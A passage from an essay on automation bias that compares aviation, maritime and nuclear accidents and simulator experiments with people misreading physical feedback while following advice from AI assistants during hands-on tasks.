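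The first officer also did not tell the captain about the force on the control. The investigators attributed this to stress. He had triggered the lever by mistake, the captain had pointed this out, and the captain's many further instructions then left him almost no room to think for himself. Like a chat assistant, the captain was telling him to push a control that the captain was not touching. The captain felt the force only when he took over, 45 seconds after the autopilots came on, and said, "What's the matter with this?"

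Even a pilot who felt the resistance might not have found it alarming. The captain had flown Boeing 747s, and the Airbus itself allowed pilots to assist the autopilot with the wheel during some parts of an approach. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) compared the designs in a letter written four months after the crash. Autopilots on Boeing and Douglas airliners disconnected in several ways when a pilot worked against them. On this Airbus, in go-around mode below 1,500 feet, force on the wheel would not disconnect the autopilot, and pushing made the stabiliser move the opposite way. The resistance would have been brief on a Boeing, but the pilot of this Airbus could not overcome it by pushing. This is mode confusion in the strict sense, because the meaning of the force depended on a setting that the pilots had misjudged or failed to change.

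The display showed go-around mode throughout, and the captain mentioned it twice while the autopilots were on. Two trim wheels beside the pilots turned as the stabiliser moved, but almost silently and in a dark cockpit. Airbus had designed a warning sound for this movement. British regulators asked for it to sound less during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it from all flight under autopilot.

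The first officer eventually made a sensible test by disconnecting the autopilots after 31 seconds. Two seconds later he reported, "I still cannot push it down," because the stabiliser had stayed where the autopilots had left it. If he had disconnected them at the start, he would have learned immediately that they were resisting him. By this point, he could easily have concluded from the result that they had never been the problem. Delay can also make a test less informative at the workbench. For example, restarting a fitting by hand is less informative once the wrench has cut new threads.

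In 1991, the pilots of an Interflug Airbus A310 also worked against the autopilot on their approach to Moscow. The NTSB wrote that they apparently did not realise they were resisting it. The aircraft pitched up severely three times, nearly stalling at the top of each climb. The pilots regained control and everyone survived.

Airbus later offered a modification that would let a push of about 15 kilograms disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change but did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines had planned to make it when the aircraft's flight computers next needed repair. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of the abnormal condition. The force the first officer was already applying would have disconnected the autopilot.

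Of the three routes, assumed completion most resembles the captain's order to push, which was safe only if go-around mode or the autopilots were off. The investigators thought he might have believed that the first officer had already changed the mode. They also considered it possible that he did not know the autopilots were on, or that he thought a pilot could overpower them. Either of these last two explanations would weaken the resemblance. The captain also differed from an assistant that simply goes on to the next step, because he kept looking at the mode display and commenting on it.

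### Royal Majesty: a buoy in the right place

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket on 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from its course and speed since the last known point, with no allowance for drift. The only signs of the change were a brief alarm and a few small letters on the display. The receiver kept supplying positions in the usual form for about 34 hours, and the autopilot steered by them.

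The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) includes the chief officer's account of looking out for the BA buoy, which marks the southern entrance to the shipping lanes into Boston. At about 16:45 he estimated the buoy was two and a half hours away. Two hours later a target appeared on the radar at the time, bearing and distance he expected. It passed on the ship's left at 19:20, within five minutes of his estimate. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he took it for the BA buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marks a wreck well west of the BA buoy.

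That echo was stronger evidence than the stiffness of a fitting that the user expects to be stiff. A ship many miles off course will seldom meet a buoy exactly where its officers expect one, so the match did support the belief that the ship was on track. The chief officer was unlucky, but a radar echo doesn't show which buoy it came from, so he could have treated the identification as provisional until someone read the letters on the buoy.

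The other evidence was much weaker than it looked. The captain came to the bridge several times and checked the ship's progress on the paper chart and on a map laid over the radar picture. But the officers had plotted the positions on the chart from the GPS, and the map overlay also used the GPS. The two would have agreed wherever the ship was, so their agreement was no evidence of its true position (a likelihood ratio of 1).

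The captain also asked three times about the buoy, which was good practice. The third time, the chief officer answered that the ship had passed it and he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had never seen it, and the captain did not ask. During the next watch, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to the left. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. He told the captain that he had seen the next buoy, BB. He later testified that he had not seen it, but that the GPS showed the ship on track and the radar might have missed the buoy.

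A second navigation system, Loran-C, could have shown whether the GPS position was right, because it worked independently, using radio signals from stations on land. Near the coast the two should have agreed to within about 500 metres. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about a mile. This is hard to reconcile with the distance the ship had drifted, so either he misread the instruments or his account was wrong. Investigators had no bridge recording to check his account against.

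Here the position display worked much like an advance description, because it led the officer to expect a buoy at a certain place and time. Unlike "it will feel stiff", this prediction was precise and could easily have turned out wrong. The precision helped less than it should have because nobody checked the match against a source that the original error could not affect.

### Three Mile Island: a lamp and a water level

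Early on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the second unit of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and pressure rose in the water that cooled the reactor. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed, but it stuck open when it should have closed within seconds. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident and reported that October.

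A lamp on the control panel lit up when the valve received electric power to open and went out when the power stopped. When the lamp went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the lamp would have gone out even if the valve had stuck open, and nothing on the panel showed the valve's position directly.

The operators' training led them to misread another sign. The relief valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank in which a cushion of steam above the water keeps the cooling system's pressure steady. Operators learned not to let the tank fill with water and lose that cushion. They also used the tank's water level to judge how much water the whole system contained, because the reactor itself had no level gauge. In nearly all the situations they had practised, a higher level in the tank did mean more water in the system.

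A leak at the top of the tank can make the water level rise while the system is losing water. As steam escaped, the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the bubbles pushed water up into the tank. Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators took the rising level to mean that the system had too much water. Within about five minutes, they had cut the pumps back sharply.

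The operators had two signs that they were misinterpreting the rising level. Pressure was falling as the level rose, which should not happen if the system is merely too full. The pipe leading away from the relief valve was also hot, and one of the plant's procedures treated a temperature above 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open. But this valve or a neighbouring one had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators were used to a hot pipe, knew of a harmless cause, and gave the heat little weight. A user who expects a sound fitting to be stiff discounts stiffness in the same way.

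Operators could easily check for a leak through the relief valve by closing a backup valve in the same line, which would stop any leak and do little harm if there was none. They closed it at 6:22 that morning, after a supervisor from the next shift had arrived, and the pressure began to recover. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake about a rising level in September 1977, when a similar valve stuck open. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was not damaged because the reactor was running at low power.

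The lamp is the clearest example of assumed completion in these accidents, because it showed only that the valve had been ordered to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The lesson about the water level was a kind of advance description, but the operators learned it during long training for a licence, and it was probably much harder to set aside than one sentence from an assistant. The operators were also dealing with a control room full of alarms, while someone fixing a sink has one joint to think about. The nuclear industry later rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms.

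### Carrying on with the plan

Several of these crews made what aviation researchers call a **plan continuation error**, which means carrying on with a plan after the situation has changed so much that the plan no longer fits. Judith Orasanu, a psychologist at NASA, and her colleagues studied 37 US airline accidents that the NTSB had attributed partly to crew error, and found that most of the crews' tactical decision errors were of this kind. A typical example is a crew that continues an approach into worsening weather when it could climb away and try again.

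According to Orasanu, a crew can make a plan continuation error by misjudging the situation, or by judging it correctly and still choosing badly. Only the first can involve misread feedback. An impatient user who suspects a crossed thread but keeps tightening makes a plan continuation error without misreading anything. The captain at Nagoya may have both misjudged the situation and chosen badly. He was still trying to land when he took the controls and felt how hard the wheel resisted.

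She explains the first kind by the order in which signs appear. Signs that support the original plan tend to be early and clear, while those against it are often ambiguous and build up gradually, so no single one seems to justify a change. The schedule, the cost of a diversion and the wish not to alarm a colleague also encourage people to carry on.

Key Dismukes, Benjamin Berman and Loukia Loukopoulos examined 19 airline accidents in *The Limits of Expertise* (2007) and found the same pattern repeatedly. They suggest that pilots' tendency to stick with a plan grows stronger as the task nears completion. They also describe pilots under heavy workload reacting to one demand after another, with no time to reconsider the whole situation. Before the Kegworth crash, for example, the captain began to review what the crew had seen and felt, but a radio message interrupted him and he never resumed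 the review.

Accidents alone cannot show that persisting is a mistake, because persisting usually turns out well. Dale Rhoda and Margo Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared radar tracks with storm data for aircraft arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth. In about two out of three encounters with a storm cell, the pilots flew through it. Almost any of those crews would have looked reckless in an accident report, but they landed safely, so there was no accident to report. Perhaps pilots are right to continue in most such cases, or perhaps landing safely leads them to accept too much risk. Deciding between these conclusions requires knowing how often continuing ends badly and what drawbacks the alternative has. The same is true of choosing between checking a fitting and trusting the assistant.

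### Judging after the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the event had ended. Those he had told rated that ending as more probable than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

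Accident investigators already know the outcome when they assess what a crew saw. Trimble wrote that, with more time on the instruments, it "should have been apparent" to the pilots which engine was behaving erratically. The NTSB blamed the Royal Majesty's second officer in part for failing to act "after several cues indicated the vessel was off course". A yellow light, some red lights and a missing buoy look like a pattern when read together in a report, but the second officer encountered them one at a time over more than an hour, along with any other lights and echoes that meant nothing.

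Some criticisms in these reports rest on recorded facts rather than hindsight. The left engine's vibration gauge was at its maximum, for example, and recorders time such facts to the second. It is harder to judge what a competent crew would have noticed, and harder still to know what the crew actually thought. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission acknowledged this uncertainty and left open which of the Nagoya pilots had switched on the autopilots and why. Dismukes and his colleagues tried to limit hindsight bias by asking why any experienced crew, knowing only what the accident crew knew at the time, might have done the same.

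Accident investigations, however careful, cannot show how often people misread physical feedback, because most of the cases that ended well are missing. After Kegworth, fan blades of the same design broke on two more 737-400s, and neither flight ended in disaster. These cases are too few to show how often pilots pick the wrong engine, and by then pilots had Kegworth as a warning.

Some of these accidents also involved time pressure that most home repairs don't. A pilot at 500 feet has seconds to decide, while someone with a stiff fitting can usually put the wrench down and think. Haste caused much of what went wrong at Nagoya and Kegworth, so those two cases may overstate the danger in home plumbing. The Royal Majesty is a better comparison in this respect because its officers had more than a day to find the error.

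A conversation with a chat assistant leaves something like a cockpit voice recording. Anyone trying to explain a stripped screw thread could read what the assistant advised and when, and what the user reported back. As at Nagoya, the record would contain nothing about the force on the user's hands unless the user had mentioned it.

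## Simulator experiments with faulty aids

An accident happens only once, so investigators can't find out what the Kegworth pilots would have done if the shuddering had continued. Experimenters can plant an error in an aid, make sure correct evidence is available, and compare the results with those of people given the same problem without the aid. In the experiments described here, the faulty aid was a checklist, a warning message, a diagnosis or an arrow in a headset, and the evidence against it was nearly always something participants could see.

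### Which engine to shut down

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had flight crews deal with an engine shutdown in a simulator. They compared two kinds of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one, and working from a checklist with working from memory. In *Automation*, her final report on a research programme for NASA, Skitka describes a scenario modelled on this incident. Automated monitoring reported severe damage to one engine, while the ordinary instruments suggested that the trouble was in the other.

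Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews will gather less information if a checklist encourages them to rely on its description of the aircraft's state instead of the instruments. They expected the same from crews who carry out the steps from memory. Those crews have no computer display to defer to, so too much faith in computers can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people have fewer occasions to look at the engine during any procedure that runs smoothly from one step to the next. An assistant that says "now that the fitting is seated" may have the same effect as a checklist item already ticked.

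In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published an experiment with pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, which have computer screens in place of most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. In one event, they received a false message about an engine fire, with no other signs of a fire. Some pilots who shut the engine down later described signs that had never appeared. More generally, pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see.

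A pilot might have imagined the confirming sign during the emergency, which could have helped persuade him to act, or he might have added it later, while putting together a sensible account of what he had done. Interviewing him after the flight can't show which happened. The false memory matters in both cases, because someone who remembers seeing confirmation has no reason to go back and check. Similarly, a person who tells an AI assistant "yes, it clicked" may honestly remember a click that never happened.

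### The same events with and without an aid

People miss signals even when they work without an aid, so missing one while using an aid doesn't show that the aid was to blame. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick addressed this problem in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka reports that 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the monitor could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

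The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the monitor gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students with the monitor followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of this group followed all six, and only one student followed none. The unaided group received no instructions, so it has no comparable error rate.

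The monitor still improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. But the gauges were always accurate, so a student who used the monitor as a reminder to check them could in principle have responded correctly to every event.

The students thought that about 18% of the monitor's instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Exaggerated trust therefore does not explain these errors very well, since people can believe that an assistant is often wrong and still follow it during a task. Their opinion of the monitor still had some influence, because students who gave higher estimates of its error rate made fewer errors. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the task made more.

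Skitka then tried to find out whether people ignored the gauges or saw them and gave them too little weight. She gave other students written scenarios that included the computer's message, the gauge readings and the reliability of each. In the scenario based on the engine shutdown, 70 students showed no overall preference for the computer, and most chose whichever source was more reliable. She concluded that the students in the flying task had probably failed to check the gauges. But the written scenarios removed two possible failures together, because students didn't have to look for the gauge reading or notice what it meant while doing something else.

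In two further scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, the students again showed no general preference for the computer, but they tended to follow whichever source recommended doing something. In the flying task, the monitor's wrong instructions called for action, while the instruments usually indicated that students should leave things alone, so some of the errors may reflect a preference for action. It isn't clear how that preference would affect someone with a stiff pipe fitting. Acting in the car scenario meant pulling over, so for her it might mean turning the wrench again or taking the fitting out.

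### Checking the right readings and missing the error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which readings people opened before they acted. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm came on, a student had to work out which part had failed, order the repair, and keep the air safe during the one-minute repair. Each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it, and then stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to identify most faults. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

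Fourteen students worked without an aid, and the other 42 had an aid that named the fault. One version of the aid did nothing more, a second also listed the steps to take, and a third carried out those steps once the student agreed. The experimenters warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before they ordered a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

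Eighteen of the 42 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. The share ranged from 36% to 50% across versions of the aid, but the differences were not statistically significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The aid's 18 earlier correct diagnoses were a good reason to expect another, but a poor reason to accept a diagnosis that the readings plainly contradicted.

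Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to catch it. The other seven had checked incompletely. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues called this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which the students kept checking the readings but no longer paid enough attention to them. In 2008 studies with nearly the same task, by contrast, most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it fully.

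The timings don't completely rule out other explanations, because a student who noticed the contradiction and immediately decided to trust the aid would also have moved on quickly. Manzey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 88 students, in which they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They asked what the aid had said, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. They classed an error as a check without awareness if the student had opened all the necessary readings but couldn't report what they showed, and as discounting if the student could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway.

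They concluded that errors can come from incomplete checking, checking without awareness and discounting. The questions test memory as well as attention, so a student who noticed a reading and forgot it within seconds would look the same as one who never took it in. But the delay was very short, so forgetting is a less likely explanation than it would be in an interview after a long flight.

In the first experiment, students completed almost 98% of the necessary checks when two readings could confirm a fault. The figure fell to 91% for the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and observe the result. Students whose aid would carry out the repair for them skipped the most checks, usually the intervention. Restarting a pipe fitting by hand is also an intervention, so if people at a sink behave like these students, they will look at the joint more readily than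 they will undo it.

### An arrow that points at the wrong object

Augmented reality should make advice easier to check, because the user can read it without looking away from the object. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested how well people check such advice. They built 48 objects from coloured toy blocks and spread them around a room. Fifty-six people wearing a headset studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then looked for it.

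The participants searched without help or with one of three cues. An arrow pointed to the object and turned into a circle when the person looked at it. A small map showed the object's position from above. An icon stayed in view and showed a picture of the object but not its location. For half the participants, all the cues were correct. For the others, 17% were wrong, and the experimenters had warned them that the cues might not be fully reliable. When a cue was wrong, the object they had studied was missing from the room and a similar one was in its place, so the correct response was to report the object as absent.

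The arrow worked best when it was right. It cut about ten seconds from an unaided search, and people chose the correct object 89% of the time. When the arrow was wrong, accuracy dropped to 13%. The map produced almost the same result. With the icon, accuracy was 80% on correct trials and 43% on wrong ones. (The paper also gives the second figure as 57% at one point, but the error rate it reports for these trials fits 43%.)

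Warden and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the cue that helps most when it is right also does the most damage when it is wrong. They cite an earlier experiment in which soldiers looked for hostile targets. Compared with a cue on a hand-held display, an arrow in a headset helped them more when it was correct and misled them more when it pointed to the wrong thing.

Deference to the arrow may not explain the whole drop from 89% to 13%. People with an arrow had to compare the object in front of them with a picture they remembered, whereas people with the icon could still see the picture. The wrong object differed from the right one only in details such as colour and shape, so some participants may have looked carefully but misremembered the picture. The wrong-cue figures also come from only two trials per person for each cue, though the drop is too large to be explained by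 the small number of trials.

People also took longer to respond when a cue was wrong, even with the arrow. Some may have noticed a mismatch, hesitated and then chosen the object anyway, much as a user might pause at a stiff joint and then keep turning. If so, a question from the aid when they hesitated might have been useful.

### What a prompt to double-check can fix

These experiments distinguish three ways people can go wrong with evidence that is available to them. They may not look at it, may look without taking it in, or may later remember something that was never there. Advice to "double-check" seems most useful for people who don't look.

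Skitka tested such a prompt on 144 students who did a similar flying task, either alone or in pairs. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the monitor. The prompt made no significant difference to how many wrong instructions they followed or how many unannounced events they missed. Having a second person to help watch the instruments made no significant difference either. Students taught that they must verify every instruction did no better than those taught only that they could.

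The prompt may have failed because it appeared with every instruction, good or bad, so it didn't indicate when checking was worthwhile. The system's instructions were also nearly always right, which would soon have made the prompt look like a formality. A rarer prompt that named a particular gauge might have worked better, but this experiment didn't include one. The result is therefore evidence against a general reminder to verify, but weaker evidence about a specific check before an irreversible step.

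Someone who looks at the evidence without taking it in has already done what the prompt asks. Eleven of the students in the life-support simulator could truthfully have said that they had checked. They needed something that made them interpret the readings before accepting the aid's diagnosis. A later paper on time pressure, also titled *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, offers some support. It found that an aid could reduce the harm that time pressure did to decisions, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. An assistant that followed this order would ask the user how the joint feels before telling her how it should feel.

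Whether a prompt helps someone with a false memory depends on what it asks her to do. If it asks whether she saw the part lock into place, she will probably rely on the same memory and say yes. If it tells her to check the part again, she can correct herself, provided the evidence is still there. A gap under a lid will still be visible, but she won't hear a click again unless she takes the part out and refits it.

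None of these failures quite matches that of the user with the crossed thread, and a prompt to double-check might only lead her to turn the fitting again without learning anything.

### Practice with failures, and accountability

Teaching people about the errors themselves was more effective than telling them to verify. In Skitka's experiment, one group learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what kinds of errors result and how to avoid them. These students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for those who learned only that they must verify and 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The improvement was modest, and the lesson had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

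Letting people see the aid fail may work better than describing failure to them. Manzey and colleagues report that in the 2008 studies, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People whose training had never included a failure were more likely to accept diagnoses without proper checks. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, some groups saw the aid make a mistake at the beginning, while others saw only correct diagnoses until the end. They found that a failure affects people more strongly than a run of successes does.

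This training would be hard to reproduce at home. In the simulator, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so the student learned quickly that the diagnosis was wrong. A faulty pipe joint may not leak for weeks, and the owner may then blame the pipe instead of the joint. Practice with failures also mainly teaches people to check more often. That would have helped the seven students who checked incompletely, but it is less clear that it would have helped the eleven who opened all the necessary readings.

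Another possible remedy, making people accountable for their decisions, had no significant effect on performance when Mosier and colleagues imposed it on some of the pilots in their 1998 experiment. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they analysed the data afterwards. Because they had not assigned the feeling at random, it may not have caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A notice in an app that the user remains responsible for the result resembles the accountability that the experimenters imposed, so this study gives little reason to expect such a notice to help much.

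### Later experiments and a language model

The same basic pattern appeared in a later air-traffic-control experiment, reported by Loft (2023) in *Automated decision aids*. Participants had to detect aircraft on conflicting paths. Compared with unaided participants, those with an aid were more accurate when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a less alarming result from an experiment with a language model, GPT-5-mini. People answered difficult written questions on subjects such as science, long documents and deception. On the 191 questions selected because the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's suggestions were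 correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when they were wrong.

Unlike the wrong advice in the simulators, the wrong suggestions did not measurably worsen people's performance. One possible reason is that people had to compare two answers, whereas the students in the life-support simulator saw a single diagnosis. But people answered fewer than three in ten of these questions correctly on their own, so bad advice could not lower their scores much. In the life-support simulator, by contrast, nearly all the students without an aid identified the critical fault.

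Xu and colleagues also found that people had few chances to correct the model, which was wrong where people were right on only 8.9% of 1,586 questions. The assisted group improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions, and seldom by overruling wrong ones. Neither this study nor the air-traffic experiment repeats the older designs, and a written question gives a person no separate instrument to consult.

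### Evidence on a screen and evidence in the hand

Almost all the contrary evidence in these experiments was visual, mostly on a screen. A force against the palm may be harder to overlook than a number among other numbers, so people doing manual work might miss fewer signals than the students did. But a gauge reading stays the same when someone reopens it, while a sensation ends when the hand stops moving, and repeating it may damage the part further. The screen experiments can't show which of these differences matters more.

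The participants also knew what their instruments meant. Students in the flying task knew that a pointer in the red required a button press and that the gauges were always accurate. Students in the life-support simulator spent most of a 4.5-hour session learning the system and its faults, and passed a test on them. Manzey and colleagues argued from this training that these students' errors did not come from poor understanding. The experiments therefore measured how often people neglect evidence they know how to read. They largely left out cases in which someone without such training, such as a novice plumber, relies on the faulty aid to explain what the evidence means.

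Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane call for roughly opposite responses. One aid indicated where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots tended to follow them even though kinaesthetic cues, which come from felt movement and force, contradicted them. This tendency was stronger with the aid that recommended a response. With either faulty aid, pilots did worse than those who had only the feel of the aircraft and the ordinary instruments.

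## Studies of people doing hands-on work with guidance

In these studies, people worked on real objects with guidance from an AI system. One research team deliberately included wrong guidance. None of the teams varied what the assistant told people to expect, so their results, which are mixed, provide only indirect evidence about misread feedback.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-six could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 could use both the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

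The researchers tested whether such models help novices learn skills that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. They set five tasks to represent that work: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to find a method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

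The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not significant. But when the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the model group was ahead at 21.

Misread feedback could produce this pattern. An assistant that always offers a next step would get novices started and keep them moving, but those who mistook a bad sign for a good one would keep working with the fault until it stopped them. The trial doesn't show that this happened, because nobody recorded how participants interpreted the physical feedback, and other explanations fit at least as well.

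Many of the steps demand very little. Four of the 22 only require a participant to report that she has started a task, and three more only require her to request materials, even if they are the wrong ones. The steps in each task also build on one another, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for a while, and the 21 leads are far from independent successes.

The contrast between steps and finished work is also weaker than it first appears. The model group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It fell behind only at the end of the DNA task. Twenty-two people in the model group made at least one nearly correct piece of DNA, compared with 18 in the internet group, but the reported rates imply that only 12 people in the model group finished the task, compared with 14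 in the internet group.

The study by Hong and colleagues is poorly suited to detecting misread physical feedback because participants learned whether their DNA was right from a sequencing report, which arrived within a day. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Many laboratory reagents are clear liquids, so participants using a wrong one may have no visible or tactile sign to misread.

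The model group's best result was in growing cells. Its success rate was 69%, against 55% for the internet group, and it succeeded about six days sooner on average. Misreading ought to do more harm in this task, which depends much more on judging by eye whether living material looks healthy, but perhaps good instructions prevented many faults. The trial was also more forgiving than plumbing. A machine counted the living cells in each sample, and participants could try as often as they liked, so someone who had misjudged a dish could fail the count and start again.

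Both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any other resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text. A video can show what a healthy dish looks like, but a novice who reads that the cells should look "healthy" still has to decide what that means. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, so anything they told a model about their work depended on their own interpretation of it. The true share may be lower, because the count leaves out images sent to Anthropic's models. But people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so a lack of pictures was probably not the main obstacle.

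The trial's results are consistent with either a real benefit or a modest harm from using the models. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

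The models dated from mid-2025. Current ones are much stronger and would probably make fewer of the errors that held back the DNA task, but it doesn't follow that they would be better at describing to a novice what a healthy dish looks like.

The benefit was much larger in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Much of this advantage seems to be lost in hands-on work. Misread feedback may be one reason, as may clumsiness, contamination and running out of time.

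Hong and colleagues also kept the chat logs and laboratory notebooks. Someone could search them for cases where a participant described something odd, a model replied that it was normal, and the sample later failed. This would find only the signs that participants mentioned, but it would be much cheaper than a new trial.

### When the guidance moves the hand

The best evidence that people can catch wrong guidance through their own bodies comes from Ho, Nith and colleagues' *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (2026). Their system guides a user by contracting her muscles with electrodes on the skin, so that her hand starts to turn a handle or squeeze a cap. A language model selects the movements based on her spoken request, a picture of what is in front of her and the position of her body.

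Twelve people each used the system on six objects. One was an unfamiliar type of window, for which the movements were correct from the start, and everyone opened it. For the other five, the first set of movements contained a deliberate error.

| Object | Planted error | Likely sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant pill bottle | Turns the cap without pushing it down | The cap stays on |
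| Magnetic nail sweeper | Pulls the release handle before collecting the nails | The nails stay on the table |
| Avocado tool | Turns the neck instead of the hand | The stone stays in |
| Disposable camera | Adds pointless elbow movements | The camera moves for no reason |
| Spray paint | Shakes the hand that isn't holding the can | Very little, since the can sprays anyway |

Participants thought aloud as they worked and could ask the system to repeat a movement, slow down or "think again". An experimenter listened and triggered movements the system had generated in advance. Anyone who said "think again" received the correct set of movements.

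Participants succeeded in 90% of the trials that began with an error. They worked around the error without asking for new instructions in 28% of trials and recovered after asking in 65%. These two figures add up to 93%, and the paper does not explain the difference. One participant noticed that the system was shaking his left hand and shook the can with his right. Another let the system turn the pill bottle's cap, saw that it wasn't working and told the system to think again.

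People have often been worse at rejecting wrong advice in screen-based tasks than in hands-on ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with written questions, people who saw a language model's suggestions adopted the wrong ones 61% of the time. One difference is that someone opening a pill bottle can tell that the advice has failed because the bottle stays shut, whereas a wrong answer to a written question looks just like a right one.

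The failures in Ho and colleagues' study support this explanation. Participants failed in five of 12 trials with the spray paint, but in only one of 48 with the other four objects that had planted errors, when someone never got the pill bottle open. The five who failed with the spray paint did paint, but they never reported understanding that the can needed shaking. Paint came out either way, so the result gave them no reason to think they had missed a step. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers required people to understand the spray can and not just use it. Still, people caught wrong guidance much more reliably when the object's response showed that it was wrong.

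Participants also had no advance description to explain the signs away. The system normally announces which parts of the body it will move and waits for the user's consent, but the researchers switched the announcement off to see how people reacted to the movements alone. Nobody told participants that the cap might take a few tries or that the sweeper would feel loose, so they had not been given a reason to discount a cap that stayed on. The study therefore shows how people respond to wrong instructions when no earlier explanation has changed how they interpret the signs.

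Other features of the study also made errors easier to catch. Five of the six objects came with a planted error, so most participants could learn within minutes that the guidance was unreliable. A wrong movement did no lasting damage, and participants could get correct guidance by saying two words. Several of the errors were also obvious. A person who wants to remove an avocado stone and feels her neck turn hardly needs a discriminating check to tell that something is wrong. One participant said that the "body's intuitions help notice errors right away". That may well be true when a neck moves for no reason, but it is less clear that intuition would help with a thread that binds half a turn too early.

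Four participants saw a purpose in movements that had none. One decided that the elbow movements were meant to bring the camera's viewfinder to their eye, and another thought they might be for checking something. The data/frame theory describes this same habit of explaining oddities away. It did no harm here because the photograph came out regardless.

Ho and colleagues did not compare muscle stimulation with spoken or written instructions, so they can't say how much of the success came from feeling the movement. Their full system stops the stimulation if the user moves against it, a feature that the Airbus at Nagoya lacked in go-around mode.

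### Instructions that leave out touch

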